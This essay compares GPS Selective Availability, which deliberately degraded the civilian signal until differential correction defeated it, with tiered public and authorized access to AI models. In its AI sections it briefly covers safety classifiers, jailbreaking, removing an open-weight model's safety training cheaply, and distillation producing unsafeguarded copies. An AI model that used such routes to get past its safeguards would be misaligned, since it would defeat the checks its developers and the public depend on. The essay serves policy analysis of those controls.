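# Public and Authorized Tiers of AI Capability: What the Degraded Civilian GPS Signal Teaches

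## GPS signals, AI models and the question of two levels of access

The United States government owns and runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a constellation of satellites whose radio signals let a receiver calculate its position and the time. The Department of Defense developed it for the armed forces and has long offered two levels of service, an open one for anyone with a receiver and a more accurate one for the US military, its allies and a few other approved users. From March 1990 to May 2000, with pauses, the government widened the gap in accuracy by adding error to the civilian signal, a policy called Selective Availability (SA). Its purpose was to keep hostile forces from getting accurate positions.

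Some AI developers now do something similar. They give the public a version of a model that withholds help with, for example, breaking into computers, and give vetted users a fuller version. Porteous and Kaplan (2026), in *GPS and the Limits of Control*, compare the two policies and treat the fate of SA as a preview of what may happen to controls on AI, though they grant that AI, unlike GPS, has no single owner. The comparison raises broader questions about giving the public a weaker version of a technology that can both help and harm, and approved users a stronger one. Does the arrangement last, can the provider enforce it, and does it help?

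People were already asking this about GPS while SA was in force. In *The Global Positioning System*, a study for the White House by the research organization RAND, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) found it extremely difficult to reconcile the civilian need for cheap, easy access for everyone with the military's need to shut adversaries out. They expected the lessons to carry over to other information technologies.

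### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time, data about its orbit, and a code, which is a fixed sequence of ones and zeros that looks random. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming one. The shift equals the signal's travel time. Multiplying this by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, gives the distance to the satellite. The satellites orbit roughly 20,000 kilometers up, so a signal from directly overhead takes about 0.067 seconds to arrive.

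With perfect clocks, distances to three satellites would fix a position in three dimensions. Receivers have cheap clocks, though, and an error of one millionth of a second puts 300 meters into every distance. What rescues the method is that the receiver's clock error is the same in every measurement. It amounts to one more unknown, and a fourth satellite supplies the extra equation. For each satellite *i* the receiver has

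ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance (engineers call it a pseudorange, because the clock error contaminates it), xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are the satellite's coordinates, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. Four such equations yield the four unknowns x, y, z and b.

The receiver has to rely on the broadcast for each satellite's clock time and orbit, and an error in either causes an error in the measured distance. If a satellite's clock is off by a tenth of a microsecond, the distance is off by 30 meters. SA introduced such errors deliberately by varying the satellites' clocks and misreporting their orbits. The atmosphere, reflected signals and noise in the receiver add further errors. The layout of the satellites magnifies or shrinks the total error, so four satellites spread widely across the sky give a better fix than four bunched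 together.

GPS receivers also send nothing back to the operator, so the operator cannot count users, identify them or turn one away. Any difference in service has to come from the signal or from what the receiver holds.

### Two codes and two services

In the 1990s the satellites broadcast two codes. The coarse acquisition code, or C/A-code, is the open code. It is 1,023 bits long and repeats every thousandth of a second, so a receiver can try every possible alignment almost at once. The precision code, or P-code, is about six trillion bits long and repeats once a week. A receiver is unlikely to find its place in that sequence without a starting point, so many military receivers locked onto the C/A-code first and used it to find their place in the P-code. The P-code gives more accurate ranges and resists jamming better. The satellites also sent it on two frequencies, while they sent the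 C/A-code on only one. A receiver can correct for distortion in the atmosphere by comparing two frequencies.

Pace and colleagues record that the government officially began encrypting the P-code on January 31, 1994. Specialists call the encrypted form the Y-code and often write P(Y)-code for both forms. A receiver without the keys cannot generate the copy of the code it needs for the alignment step, so it cannot use the code in the ordinary way. However, makers of surveying equipment found "codeless" techniques that take some measurements from the military signal without decrypting it, according to *GPS Accuracy*, a US government information page.

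The codes correspond to two services. The Standard Positioning Service used only the C/A-code and was free to anyone in the world. The Precise Positioning Service added the P(Y)-code, and its receivers held keys that also let them remove the error introduced by Selective Availability.

To compare the two services one needs a measure of accuracy, and the usual one is 2 drms, twice the root mean square of the distance error. The National Research Council, in *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study by a committee of experts with the same title as RAND's, defines it for horizontal positions as

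2 drms = 2 × √(σN² + σE²)

where σN and σE are the standard deviations of the errors to the north and to the east. In plain terms it is the radius of a circle around the true position that holds about 95 percent of the fixes. The exact share runs from about 95.5 percent, when nearly all the error lies along one line, to about 98.2 percent, when it is equal in all directions. An error of some 35 meters in each direction gives a 2 drms of about 100 meters, and half of the fixes then fall within about 42 meters of the truth.

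That 100 meters was the specified accuracy of the civilian service. The National Research Council gives 16 meters for the military service, but it uses a different measure, spherical error probable, which is the radius of a sphere that contains half of the position fixes. Porteous and Kaplan compare 101.2 meters with 16.4 and appear to mix the two measures, which makes the gap look larger than it was. At the 95 percent level, the military figure was about 21 meters. The committee estimated the accuracy of the civilian signal without SA at around 30 meters, so by its estimate deliberate degradation accounted for about 70 of the 79 meters between the services. Recent tests at the time had achieved 5 to 10 meters, though results depended heavily on the atmosphere and the equipment.

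### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Most current models learn to do this from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's weights as the numbers, adjusted repeatedly during training, that set the strength of the connections inside it. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it.

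A developer can keep a model's weights on its own machines and let users send requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights for download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer who hosts a model can still monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model after release. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. They cite one experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

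GPS falls somewhere between a hosted AI model and one whose weights are published. The Air Force could alter the signal for everyone at any moment, but it could not see who was receiving it. A company that hosts a model can change the service, observe individual accounts and cut them off. Once the company publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to the copies people download.

One common safeguard on hosted models is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests for signs of misuse and stops the main model from answering requests it flags. The simplest alternative to an answer is a refusal. Another is fallback, in which a less capable model handles the request. Anthropic uses fallback in its model Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Trying to get around such safeguards with specially built prompts is called jailbreaking.

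Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and it does not require the teacher's weights. Someone with ordinary access can collect enough answers to build a model with some of the same abilities, and that model may have none of the original's safeguards.

Much of what these models can do is dual use, meaning that the same ability serves good and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of predicting how a genetic change will affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This helps researchers design gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. An accurate GPS position is also dual use, because it can guide a cruise missile as well as a ship.

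### What counts as a tier

A public tier is the version of a service that anyone can use, and an authorized tier is the fuller version, open only to users whom the provider or a government has approved. GPS has these two tiers in its Standard and Precise Positioning Services. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are also a public and an authorized tier. They share one underlying model, but the public version has more safeguards.

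Companies commonly charge more for a better product, but these price tiers differ from authorized tiers because anyone who pays gets access. For example, Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, however, both cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $50 per million of output. Customers needed approval to use Mythos 5 and could not get access by paying more.

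Staged release is harder to tell apart from a tier. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places gradual or staged access among six levels that run from fully closed to fully open. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer starting with a small, selected group, watching for problems while they are still easy to contain, and then widening access step by step. The early steps look like a tier, since some people have the system and others do not. But a staged release is meant to end with later users getting what the early ones had, whereas a tier keeps something back from the public for as long as it lasts.

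Real cases mix staged release with tiered access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in April 2026, and about two months later it gave the general public a model of the same class. The delay was a staged release, but the public version's fallback on sensitive requests is a tier. In hindsight, Selective Availability, which ended in 2000, could also be seen as a staged release that took ten years.

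Proposals for tiered access also differ in purpose. Toh and Jain want regulators to sort access by capability and risk, with open systems for learning at the bottom and recorded, vetted access to the most capable systems at the top. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which deals with cybersecurity, starts from the needs of defenders. Its approach, "differential access," promotes wide use of weaker capabilities, manages access to riskier ones, and denies the most dangerous to all but a select few. On that view, a scheme fails if it keeps attackers out but never gets the tools to the hospitals and software maintainers who need them.

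### Stable, enforceable, counterproductive

A two-tier arrangement is stable if a gap persists between what approved users have and what everyone else can in practice get from any source, regardless of the official specification. For GPS, the gap can be measured in meters. AI has no such unit, and the gap may be wide for writing attack software but close to zero for writing business letters, so anyone describing its size has to specify the task.

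A two-tier system is enforceable if the provider can keep unauthorized people out of the authorized tier. Enforcement fails when someone steals a key, leaks the weights, gets in with a false identity, or jailbreaks the public version to get an ability reserved for approved users. Enforcement is a matter of degree. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks entirely, and aims to make them take so much time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

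A breach narrows the gap between the two tiers, but the gap can also close while the access controls hold, so an enforceable gap is not necessarily a stable one. Civilians who wanted better positions in the 1990s did not need the military's keys. They could use differential GPS, in which a receiver at a known location measures the error in the signal and sends out a correction. Russia's GLONASS satellites also broadcast a civilian signal about as good as the American one would have been without SA. *Asymmetry by Design* identifies the same openings in AI, where an adversary shut out of the best model can turn to open-source models just behind it or develop its own.

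An arrangement is counterproductive if it worsens the harm it targets, or if it causes other harms greater than the one it prevents. In cybersecurity the harm is successful attacks, and a restriction could lead to more of them if defenders lose access to tools while attackers find equivalents elsewhere. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this danger an "offensive overhang". A restriction can also burden people with no part in the conflict. The National Research Council pointed to car navigation, which needed accuracy of 5 to 20 meters and so depended on differential corrections. Many users could have done without these corrections if SA had ended and the basic system had improved.

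The harm a restriction prevents depends on what would happen without it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger a release adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. The National Research Council reasoned the same way about weapons. It noted that an enemy limited to 100-meter accuracy could still do serious damage, so degrading accuracy from 30 meters to 100 improved safety less than one might expect from the figures. It also concluded that jamming the signal in a war zone would be worth doing at either level of accuracy.

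A restriction can also be worth imposing even if it isn't stable. The National Research Council called SA "a strategy that ultimately will fail" and wanted it set to zero immediately. Porteous and Kaplan, writing after the outcome was known, agree that SA could not last but deny that it was a failure, because it was in place while the military developed local jamming and began work on a more secure signal of its own.

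## Why and how the civilian GPS signal was degraded

The Defense Department did not at first intend to add error to the civilian signal, because it expected the open code, called the C/A-code, to be inaccurate enough already. According to the National Research Council, the designers of GPS expected the military code to be accurate to 10 meters and the C/A-code to 100 meters.

They also had reason to expect civilian demand. The Navy had coded the signals of Transit, its earlier satellite navigation system, to exclude unauthorized users, but civilian pressure led to the release of the codes in 1967. McLaughlin (1997) writes in *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* that by 1983 Transit had nearly 39,000 users, only 800 of them military. With two GPS codes of different quality, the department could offer civilians the lower-quality one and keep the better one for itself.

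### From 100 meters to 500 and back

Tests of the first satellites, called Block I, upset this plan. Gerald Dinneen, an assistant secretary of defense, told a House subcommittee on February 21, 1980, that the department had originally worried only about the military signal and had thought the civilian one too inaccurate to be militarily useful. Tests with actual hardware, he said, showed the civilian signal to be "much better than we anticipated." Beser and Parkinson, the Air Force colonel who had led the development of GPS, reprinted his testimony in *The Application of NAVSTAR Differential GPS to Civil Helicopter Operations* (1981). They put the standard deviation of the error at about 16 meters with the military code and 32 meters with the civilian one, a twofold difference where the designers had expected a tenfold one.

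In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 meters. The Defense Department settled on about 200 meters circular error probable (CEP), meaning that half of the fixes fall within 200 meters of the true position. This is equivalent to 500 meters in 2 drms, the measure for 95 percent of fixes. Dinneen described the level as somewhat more accurate than the Joint Chiefs had advised, so their figures were presumably in CEP too.

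He said he chose 200 meters because it was the threshold for potentially widespread use in civil aviation and shipping, and because it would not seriously endanger national security in the mid-1980s. The Department of Transportation had objected that civilians could do little with a system whose accuracy was not guaranteed at all times. Under pressure from that department and from Congress, the Pentagon proposed a continuous civilian service in the Federal Radionavigation Plan of July 1980 and projected that its accuracy would improve over time.

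Beser and Parkinson explain that the Pentagon could consider a compromise because a navigation system can lose some accuracy and still be useful. A fix that is off by 200 meters is a poor way to aim a bomb, but it still helps a ship in mid-ocean. With some communications systems, any access by an outsider can do severe damage, so the operator has to keep outsiders out entirely.

On June 28, 1983, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering announced that the civilian accuracy level would be 100 meters instead of 500. The designers had originally expected this accuracy from the C/A-code itself, so the department would now deliberately add error to produce a gap between civilian and military accuracy that it had once expected to exist without intervention.

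The Department of Defense could not yet degrade the civilian signal, because full Selective Availability (SA) required the next generation of satellites, Block II. Pace and colleagues write that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger delayed the launch of these satellites by 24 months. The first was launched in February 1989, and the department switched on SA on March 25, 1990. Beser and Parkinson had thought continuous degradation unlikely, but the department degraded the signal for most of the next ten years.

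### What the shooting down of flight 007 changed

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people aboard. On September 16 the White House announced that President Reagan was prepared to let civilian aircraft use GPS once it became operational, which the administration expected in 1988.

The popular story is that this is how GPS opened to civilians. *Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (McGee, 1999), an Army staff college monograph, goes further and presents SA as the Pentagon's response to Reagan's decision. Pace and colleagues call the announcement the first American statement on civil use. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) still describes the shooting as a major turning point for GPS.

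The dates rule it out. According to The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*, the Pentagon memo that set up the GPS program in April 1973 already called for considering civil users' needs in designing the satellites. The program's July 1974 management plan described the C/A-code as a signal "in the clear to both the military and civil user." Dinneen discussed civilian access and its degradation before Congress in 1980. In April 1981 the department published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, projecting a worldwide civilian service accurate to 200 meters. Even the change to 100 meters came two months before the shooting.

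Civilians were also using the test satellites by then. Beser and Parkinson describe a small group, mainly in oil exploration, that was willing to pay $150,000 to $300,000 for GPS equipment because more accurate positioning greatly improved its operations.

McLaughlin concludes that Reagan announced what was already a "done deal." That seems right about access, though a president's public promise to airlines worldwide carried more weight than a projection in a planning document. The White House did not mention accuracy or offer anything that civilians could use before the system was complete. The department did not declare the civilian service operational until December 1993.

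The shooting may have had more effect on the price. William Wooden of the Defense Mapping Agency reported in *Navstar Global Positioning System Overview* (1984) that Congress had directed that civilian users pay for GPS. The planned fee was $370 a year for each civilian receiver and $3,700 for each receiver that used the precise service, and a "user charge device" would control access to the civilian signal. After the shooting, members of Congress submitted resolutions to drop the charges. Wooden thought it premature to count on that, and the White House statement did not mention fees. In September 1991, eight years after the shooting, the Federal Aviation Administration promised the world's airlines a free service.

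If the fees had survived, the civilian service would have had its own access control. Without them, anyone could receive the open signal, and the government could limit what people got from it only by changing the signal.

### Dither, epsilon and the keys

Selective Availability (SA) had two components. One, called dither, varied the satellites' clocks, so the signal left slightly earlier or later than the receiver assumed. The other, called epsilon, falsified the orbital data, so the receiver measured its distance from the wrong satellite position.

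The effect on the calculation is easiest to see by writing the measured distance to satellite *i* as

ρᵢ = rᵢ + c·b + sᵢ + nᵢ

where rᵢ is the true distance, c·b is the effect of the receiver's own clock error, sᵢ is the deliberate error and nᵢ is the sum of all the accidental ones. For dither, sᵢ is the clock shift multiplied by the speed of light. For epsilon, it is the part of the satellite's false displacement that lies along the line to the receiver, since a small sideways displacement hardly changes the distance.

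The deliberate error has to differ from satellite to satellite to affect the receiver's computed position. If every sᵢ were the same, the receiver would absorb it into b, an unknown it already solves for, and only its clock would be wrong.

The error also has to change slowly, or a receiver could average much of it away within seconds. According to the National Research Council, the Defense and Transportation departments had agreed on limits. The error in distance could change by no more than 2 meters per second, and its acceleration was to stay within 8 millimeters per second squared about 95 percent of the time. At half that acceleration, an error that starts at zero takes nearly two minutes to reach 24 meters. A stationary user would see the reported position wander around the true one over minutes.

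Dither also affected the military code, because the same clock drives both codes. Epsilon affected it too, for any receiver that used the broadcast orbit. Approved users therefore received a signal with the same errors, but their receivers contained a security module that, with the right keys, removed both components completely. A keyed receiver could calculate the equation's sᵢ term for each satellite and subtract it, leaving only the accidental errors. This was possible because the operator had generated the deliberate error in a way that a keyholder could reproduce, even though it looked random to others.

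Only the National Command Authority, meaning the president or the secretary of defense acting with the president's approval, could change the level of error. It could raise the error above 100 meters or remove it, and it reduced the error during the Gulf War.

### The error budget

In 1995 the National Research Council committee published an error budget, a list of each source of error in a measured distance and its size. Each figure is a standard deviation in meters. The right-hand column gives the squares used in the calculation.

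| Source of error | Range error (m) | Squared (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 576.00 |
| Ionosphere (upper atmosphere) | 7.0 | 49.00 |
| Accidental clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 12.96 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Troposphere (lower atmosphere) | 0.7 | 0.49 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so their standard deviations do not simply add up. Their squares do, and the total is the square root of the sum:

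- With SA: √(576.00 + 66.14) = √642.14 ≈ 25.3 meters
- Without SA: √66.14 ≈ 8.1 meters

These are errors in distance. To turn them into errors in position, the committee multiplied by a factor for the layout of the satellites, the horizontal dilution of precision (HDOP), which it took to be 2.0. The result is the root mean square of the horizontal error, and 2 drms is twice that:

2 drms = 2 × HDOP × range error

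- With SA: 2 × 2.0 × 25.3 = 101.2 meters
- Without SA: 2 × 2.0 × 8.13 = 32.5 meters

SA accounts for 576 of the 642 square meters, or about 90 percent, so with SA on, reducing other errors would improve accuracy only slightly. Eliminating the ionospheric error altogether would improve a civilian receiver's accuracy from 101 meters to about 97 with SA on, but from 32.5 meters to about 17 with SA off. The committee therefore listed the chance to make further improvements among the benefits of ending SA.

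The budget probably understates how much SA reduced accuracy, since tests without SA had achieved 5 to 10 meters. If the geometry factor in those tests was 2.0, even 10 meters implies a range error of only 2.5 meters, which is less than the budget's figure for accidental clock and orbit errors alone. In good conditions, SA therefore made civilian position errors roughly ten times larger, or more, rather than three times larger as the budget implies.

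The civilian error also depended on satellite geometry, and could exceed 100 meters when satellites were badly placed or out of service. The committee reported that a receiver in Chicago was accurate to within 100 meters 99.2 percent of the time, which means it fell short for about 11 minutes a day. It estimated that turning SA off would reduce that time to less than a minute.

SA also made broken satellites harder to detect. A receiver that picks up six or more satellites can check their signals against one another and reject one that doesn't fit the rest, but a real fault is hard to identify when every measured distance may be off by 25 meters. The committee found that, with 21 satellites working, aircraft on one common type of landing approach could use this check 81 percent of the time with SA and 91 percent of the time without it.

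### The Defense Department's case

The department's argument for SA, as the National Research Council committee recorded it, comes down to four premises:

1. An enemy who wants satellite navigation will use the signal that takes the least effort, which is the C/A-code.
2. Better accuracy would make the enemy's weapons more effective.
3. SA prevents an enemy who relies on the C/A-code from getting that accuracy.
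4. American forces hold keys, so they lose nothing.

If all four conditions hold, Selective Availability (SA) gives American forces an advantage in any war in which both sides navigate by GPS. The Department of Defense measured this advantage using circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the true position that contains half of the position fixes. The specified CEP for its own forces was 8 meters, while an enemy's would be about 12.5 meters without SA and 42 meters with it.

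The claim about least effort was a judgment about how foreign militaries behave. Department officials conceded that differential correction could defeat SA, but they thought adversaries were much more likely to use the uncorrected signal because correction took more work and skill. The committee replied that an enemy sophisticated enough to operate GPS-guided weapons could also install a correction system or use a commercial one. The committee seems to have the better argument about guided weapons, but its argument is less convincing for a poorly equipped army that buys civilian receivers for navigation.

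How much accuracy matters depends on the target. Suppose that navigation error is the only reason a weapon misses, and that it is equal in all directions. The chance of landing within a distance R of the target is then

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

A weapon that must land within 12.5 meters of its target, such as a bunker, has a 50 percent chance of doing so without SA and about a 6 percent chance with it. With SA, an attacker would need about 11 independent shots to match the odds of one shot without it. The chance of hitting a target 100 meters in radius is nearly 100 percent without SA and still 98 percent with it. The premise is therefore sound for small, hard targets, but, as the committee pointed out, it fails for an enemy who wants to terrorize a city with chemical or biological weapons.

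Beser and Parkinson had raised a different doubt in 1981, when they examined how an enemy might use GPS. They judged the civilian code to be of little value in battle, however accurate it was, because American forces could jam it or imitate it with false signals. They thought the military code had considerable value, but the department could deny it to an enemy through encryption. Their view is hard to reconcile with the policy, because SA was meant to degrade the signal they thought an enemy could least rely on. Dinneen had also acknowledged that the civilian signal was easier to jam, but he said it could still improve an adversary's capabilities.

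SA denies accuracy to a receiver that relies on the satellites alone, but it may not do so when the receiver can also use corrections broadcast by others. Some officials answered that American forces could find and destroy local correction stations, or jam them. But a military that can jam corrections in a war zone can generally jam the civilian signal there too, which reduces its need for SA.

American units avoided the added error only if they had keyed receivers. The Defense Department had too few of these receivers in the Gulf War, so the government reduced the error in the civilian signal.

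None of this explains why the error had to be on in peacetime. Pace and colleagues thought the case for peacetime use would be more compelling if the United States faced a mobile nuclear force that could use GPS to fix its position before a first strike, as Soviet missile submarines once might have. The Cold War was ending when SA came on in March 1990.

Officials said in interviews that the department had two other reasons. It feared that an accurate civilian signal would speed the spread of GPS among foreign militaries. It also feared that if it turned SA off, it might be unable to turn it back on in wartime, because important civilian users would have come to depend on the better signal. In 1981, Beser and Parkinson had focused instead on whether an enemy would ever pay to equip its forces with a system that the United States could degrade at will. That threat might deter an enemy even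 while SA was off, but only if the enemy believed that Washington would carry it out despite the harm to every airline and shipping company that had come to rely on the signal.

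## How differential correction removed the error

Engineers had developed differential correction, the method that defeated Selective Availability (SA), before the Defense Department switched SA on. In 1983, the year the department settled on an accuracy of 100 meters for civilians, receiver manufacturers and the Department of Transportation began drafting a standard format for broadcasting corrections to GPS, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *DGPS Development History*. In 1987 the Coast Guard, which maintains marine navigation aids, showed that such broadcasts could make the civilian service accurate to within 10 meters. The satellites could not yet produce full SA, so the trial corrected only accidental errors, but the same arithmetic removes deliberate ones.

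The Coast Guard was interested in the method, differential GPS (DGPS), because ships entering a harbor need accuracy of 8 to 20 meters. Neither GPS service was that accurate, so even military keys would not have been enough.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

DGPS relies on a reference station, a receiver whose exact position a surveyor has already established. The station runs the usual GPS calculation backward, using its known position to find the errors in the distances. For each satellite overhead:

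1. The station calculates the distance it should measure, using its surveyed position and the orbit that the satellite broadcasts.
2. It measures the distance and subtracts the calculated figure. The difference is the error.
3. It compares successive measurements to find how fast the error is changing.
4. It broadcasts a correction (the error with its sign reversed), the correction's rate of change and the time of the measurement.
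5. A nearby user's receiver adds the correction to its own measured distance to the same satellite, then solves for position in the usual way.

If the station took its measurement at time t₀ and the user takes one at time t, the user's receiver computes

corrected ρᵢ = measured ρᵢ + Cᵢ + Rᵢ × (t − t₀)

where Cᵢ is the correction for satellite *i* and Rᵢ is its rate of change. The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out clock errors. A boat some tens of kilometers from the station measures its distance to the same satellite five seconds after the station does.

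| Quantity | Meters |
|---|---|
| Station's calculated distance | 21,400,000.0 |
| Station's measured distance | 21,400,031.0 |
| Error at the station | +31.0, growing by 0.4 per second |
| Correction the station broadcasts | −31.0, changing by −0.4 per second |
| Boat's measured distance, 5 seconds later | 21,412,634.1 |
| Correction after 5 seconds | −31.0 − (0.4 × 5) = −33.0 |
| Boat's corrected distance | 21,412,601.1 |
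| Boat's true distance | 21,412,600.0 |

The boat's error in distance falls from 34.1 meters to 1.1. Its receiver does the same for every other satellite in the broadcast.

Errors in the station's clock hardly matter. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Differential Global Positioning System Broadcast Standard* (1993) allows the clock to be off by about 100 billionths of a second, which shifts every correction by 30 meters. Because the shift is the same for all satellites, it becomes part of the user's clock error and does not affect the position.

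This procedure did not require anyone to work out how the Air Force generated the deliberate error or to separate it from the accidental ones. A reference station needed no keys because it measured only the total error, which the Air Force could not hide from a receiver whose position was already accurately known.

### Which errors cancel

Correction works to the extent that the station and the user have the same error. Dither, the part of SA that varied the satellites' clocks, canceled because a shift in a satellite's clock changes every receiver's measured distance to that satellite by the same amount. Accidental clock errors cancel for the same reason. Atmospheric delays nearly cancel for receivers close together, since the signals reach them through almost the same air.

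Receiver noise and reflected signals differ from one antenna to the next, so a differential correction does not remove them. By the National Research Council's figures and its formula for position, these two errors alone would give a horizontal accuracy of about 8 meters, which fits the Coast Guard's promise of better than 10 and is well within the military service's 21. A civilian with a correction could get a better position than a soldier with a keyed receiver, because the keys removed only the deliberate error, while the correction also removed most of the accidental ones.

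Errors in the broadcast orbit cancel less well as the user moves away from the station. Suppose the broadcast puts a satellite 100 meters to one side of its true position. A station and a user 200 kilometers apart view the satellite, some 20,000 kilometers up, along lines that differ by about 200 / 20,000 = 0.01 radian. The errors in their computed distances to the satellite therefore differ by at most about 100 × 0.01 = 1 meter. Epsilon, the part of SA that falsified the orbits, was thus a weak defense against correction from a nearby station. The Air Force would have had to broadcast a satellite position more than 2 kilometers off to leave 24 meters of error at that separation.

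The atmosphere also differs more between the station and the user as they get farther apart. The Coast Guard's rule of thumb is half a meter of error close to the station, plus 1 meter for every 150 kilometers of separation and 1.5 meters for the user's equipment, for a total of 4 meters at 300 kilometers. Much farther out, the station and the user begin to receive signals from different satellites, and a correction for a satellite the user cannot receive is useless. The Coast Guard told its users not to rely on a beacon more than 300 statute miles (about 480 kilometers) away.

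### Ten seconds or twenty-two minutes

A correction also goes stale. The station sends the rate at which the error is changing, so a steady drift does no harm, but the user's receiver cannot anticipate a change in that rate. If the error accelerates at a constant *a*, a correction that is *t* seconds old is wrong by

d = ½ × a × t²

The National Research Council used this formula to work out how often a station had to send new corrections under SA. It allowed 0.2 meters for this source of error and took 0.004 meters per second squared as the typical acceleration:

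t = √(2d / a) = √(0.4 / 0.004) = √100 = 10 seconds

Without SA, only the natural wandering of the satellite's atomic clock remains, which the committee put at 5 parts in 10 trillion. Multiplied by the speed of light, this gives an error that grows by 0.00015 meters per second and takes 1,333 seconds, or about 22 minutes, to reach 0.2 meters. SA therefore made corrections become outdated about 130 times faster.

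Delays longer than 10 seconds quickly produce large errors, because the error grows with the square of the delay. The table shows the error in measured distance at the typical acceleration, at the agreed 95 percent level for SA, and at the absolute limit of 19 millimeters per second squared. The figures are calculated for constant acceleration.

| Age of correction | Typical (0.004 m/s²) | 95 percent level (0.008 m/s²) | Limit (0.019 m/s²) |
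|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 1.0 m |
| 30 seconds | 1.8 m | 3.6 m | 8.6 m |
| 60 seconds | 7.2 m | 14.4 m | 34.2 m |

With corrections 60 seconds old, the typical error of 7.2 meters was close to the 8.1 meters that the National Research Council estimated for a civilian receiver with no SA and no correction. A user with minute-old corrections therefore had about the same accuracy as without SA, but lost the extra accuracy that makes DGPS attractive. The Coast Guard required receivers to discard corrections after 30 seconds.

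The National Research Council concluded that DGPS would still work if the Defense Department increased SA. A station can measure an error of 240 meters as easily as one of 24. The speed at which the error changes matters more, but the update interval shrinks only with the square root of the error's acceleration. An error ten times larger that varied in the same pattern would therefore have cut the interval from 10 seconds to about 3. Civilian users without corrections would have faced the full tenfold increase in error.

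Fresh corrections need a radio link, but a slow one is enough. Most Coast Guard beacons sent 100 bits per second, and some in busy or narrow waterways sent 200. At the lower rate, a receiver using nine satellites had to miss four updates in a row before a correction expired. The Coast Guard was prepared to drop to 50 bits per second if SA ended permanently. Corrections would then last far longer, but the rate could not go lower because the beacons also had to warn ships within seconds if a satellite failed.

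Users needed extra equipment to receive the link, and sometimes a subscription. The National Research Council put the extra cost of a receiver equipped for DGPS at several hundred dollars. People who did not need an immediate answer could do without the link by recording their measurements and applying the corrections later, as surveyors often did. By 1999 the government supported this method by archiving data from every Coast Guard station on the internet, free to anyone.

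### Commercial networks, beacons and satellites

Private companies were selling corrections worldwide by the mid-1990s. The British firm Racal Survey ran a service called SkyFix, which had more than 25 reference stations around the globe and advertised an accuracy of 3 to 5 meters. It relayed corrections through four communications satellites that covered everywhere except the polar regions. John E. Chance & Associates, an American affiliate of the Dutch group Fugro, advertised an accuracy of 53 centimeters for its Starfix II service. ACCQPOINT planned to use an inaudible part of the signal from some 500 FM radio stations to send corrections to a receiver only slightly larger than a pager.

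These companies encrypted their corrections so that only paying customers could use them. They introduced the kind of access control that Congress had once planned for the civilian GPS signal and then dropped, and their only requirement was payment.

Smaller networks came and went too quickly for anyone to count. The National Research Council noted that surveyors might set up a temporary station, use it and take it down several times in one day.

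The committee found that at least a dozen federal agencies, including the Defense Department, also operated permanent DGPS stations or planned to. The Coast Guard already owned a chain of radio beacons along the coasts, which ships used for direction finding. It added corrections to the beacons' signals and declared the service operational on January 30, 1996. By March 15, 1999, the network met its full standards, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Differential Global Positioning System (DGPS)* (1999). It covered the coasts of the continental United States, the Great Lakes, Puerto Rico, and parts of Alaska, Hawaii and the Mississippi basin. Anyone with a suitable receiver could use it, and many foreign countries set up services on the same model.

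The Coast Guard then began to extend the network inland, with the Federal Railroad Administration as sponsor. Planners intended it for train control, precision farming and weather forecasting. The Federal Highway Administration (1999) estimated that nationwide coverage would take at least 67 more stations.

Aircraft cross the country too fast to keep switching between local beacons, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), with 24 reference stations, two master stations and several satellites in fixed positions above the equator. A local station combines all of a satellite's errors into a single correction, which is accurate only near that station. A wide-area system compares measurements from many stations and sends a separate correction for each satellite's orbit. A receiver can then calculate the effect at its own location, which largely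 prevents the loss of accuracy with distance from a station.

WAAS would also serve purposes unrelated to SA. *Wide area augmentation of the Global Positioning System*, a Stanford University paper, explains that WAAS satellites would broadcast their own ranging signals, giving receivers more satellites to use, and that the ground network would monitor the health of the GPS satellites. The FAA wanted the system by the end of 1997, but in July 2000, two months after SA ended, the trade magazine Aviation Today still described it as a future service.

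### One government on both sides

The government was now paying one set of agencies to cancel an error that another agency was paying to insert. This was contradictory, but much of the spending would have happened even without SA. The National Research Council expected that turning SA off would improve civilian accuracy to about 30 meters, which was still too coarse for harbors. The committee also thought that basic GPS would fall short of the FAA's requirements for availability and timely warnings, so WAAS or something like it would still be necessary.

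Differential stations could also warn ships of a faulty satellite within seconds. Without that warning, the satellite could mislead users for two to six hours before the GPS control station caught it. The Coast Guard considered the warnings even more valuable for safety than the gain in accuracy.
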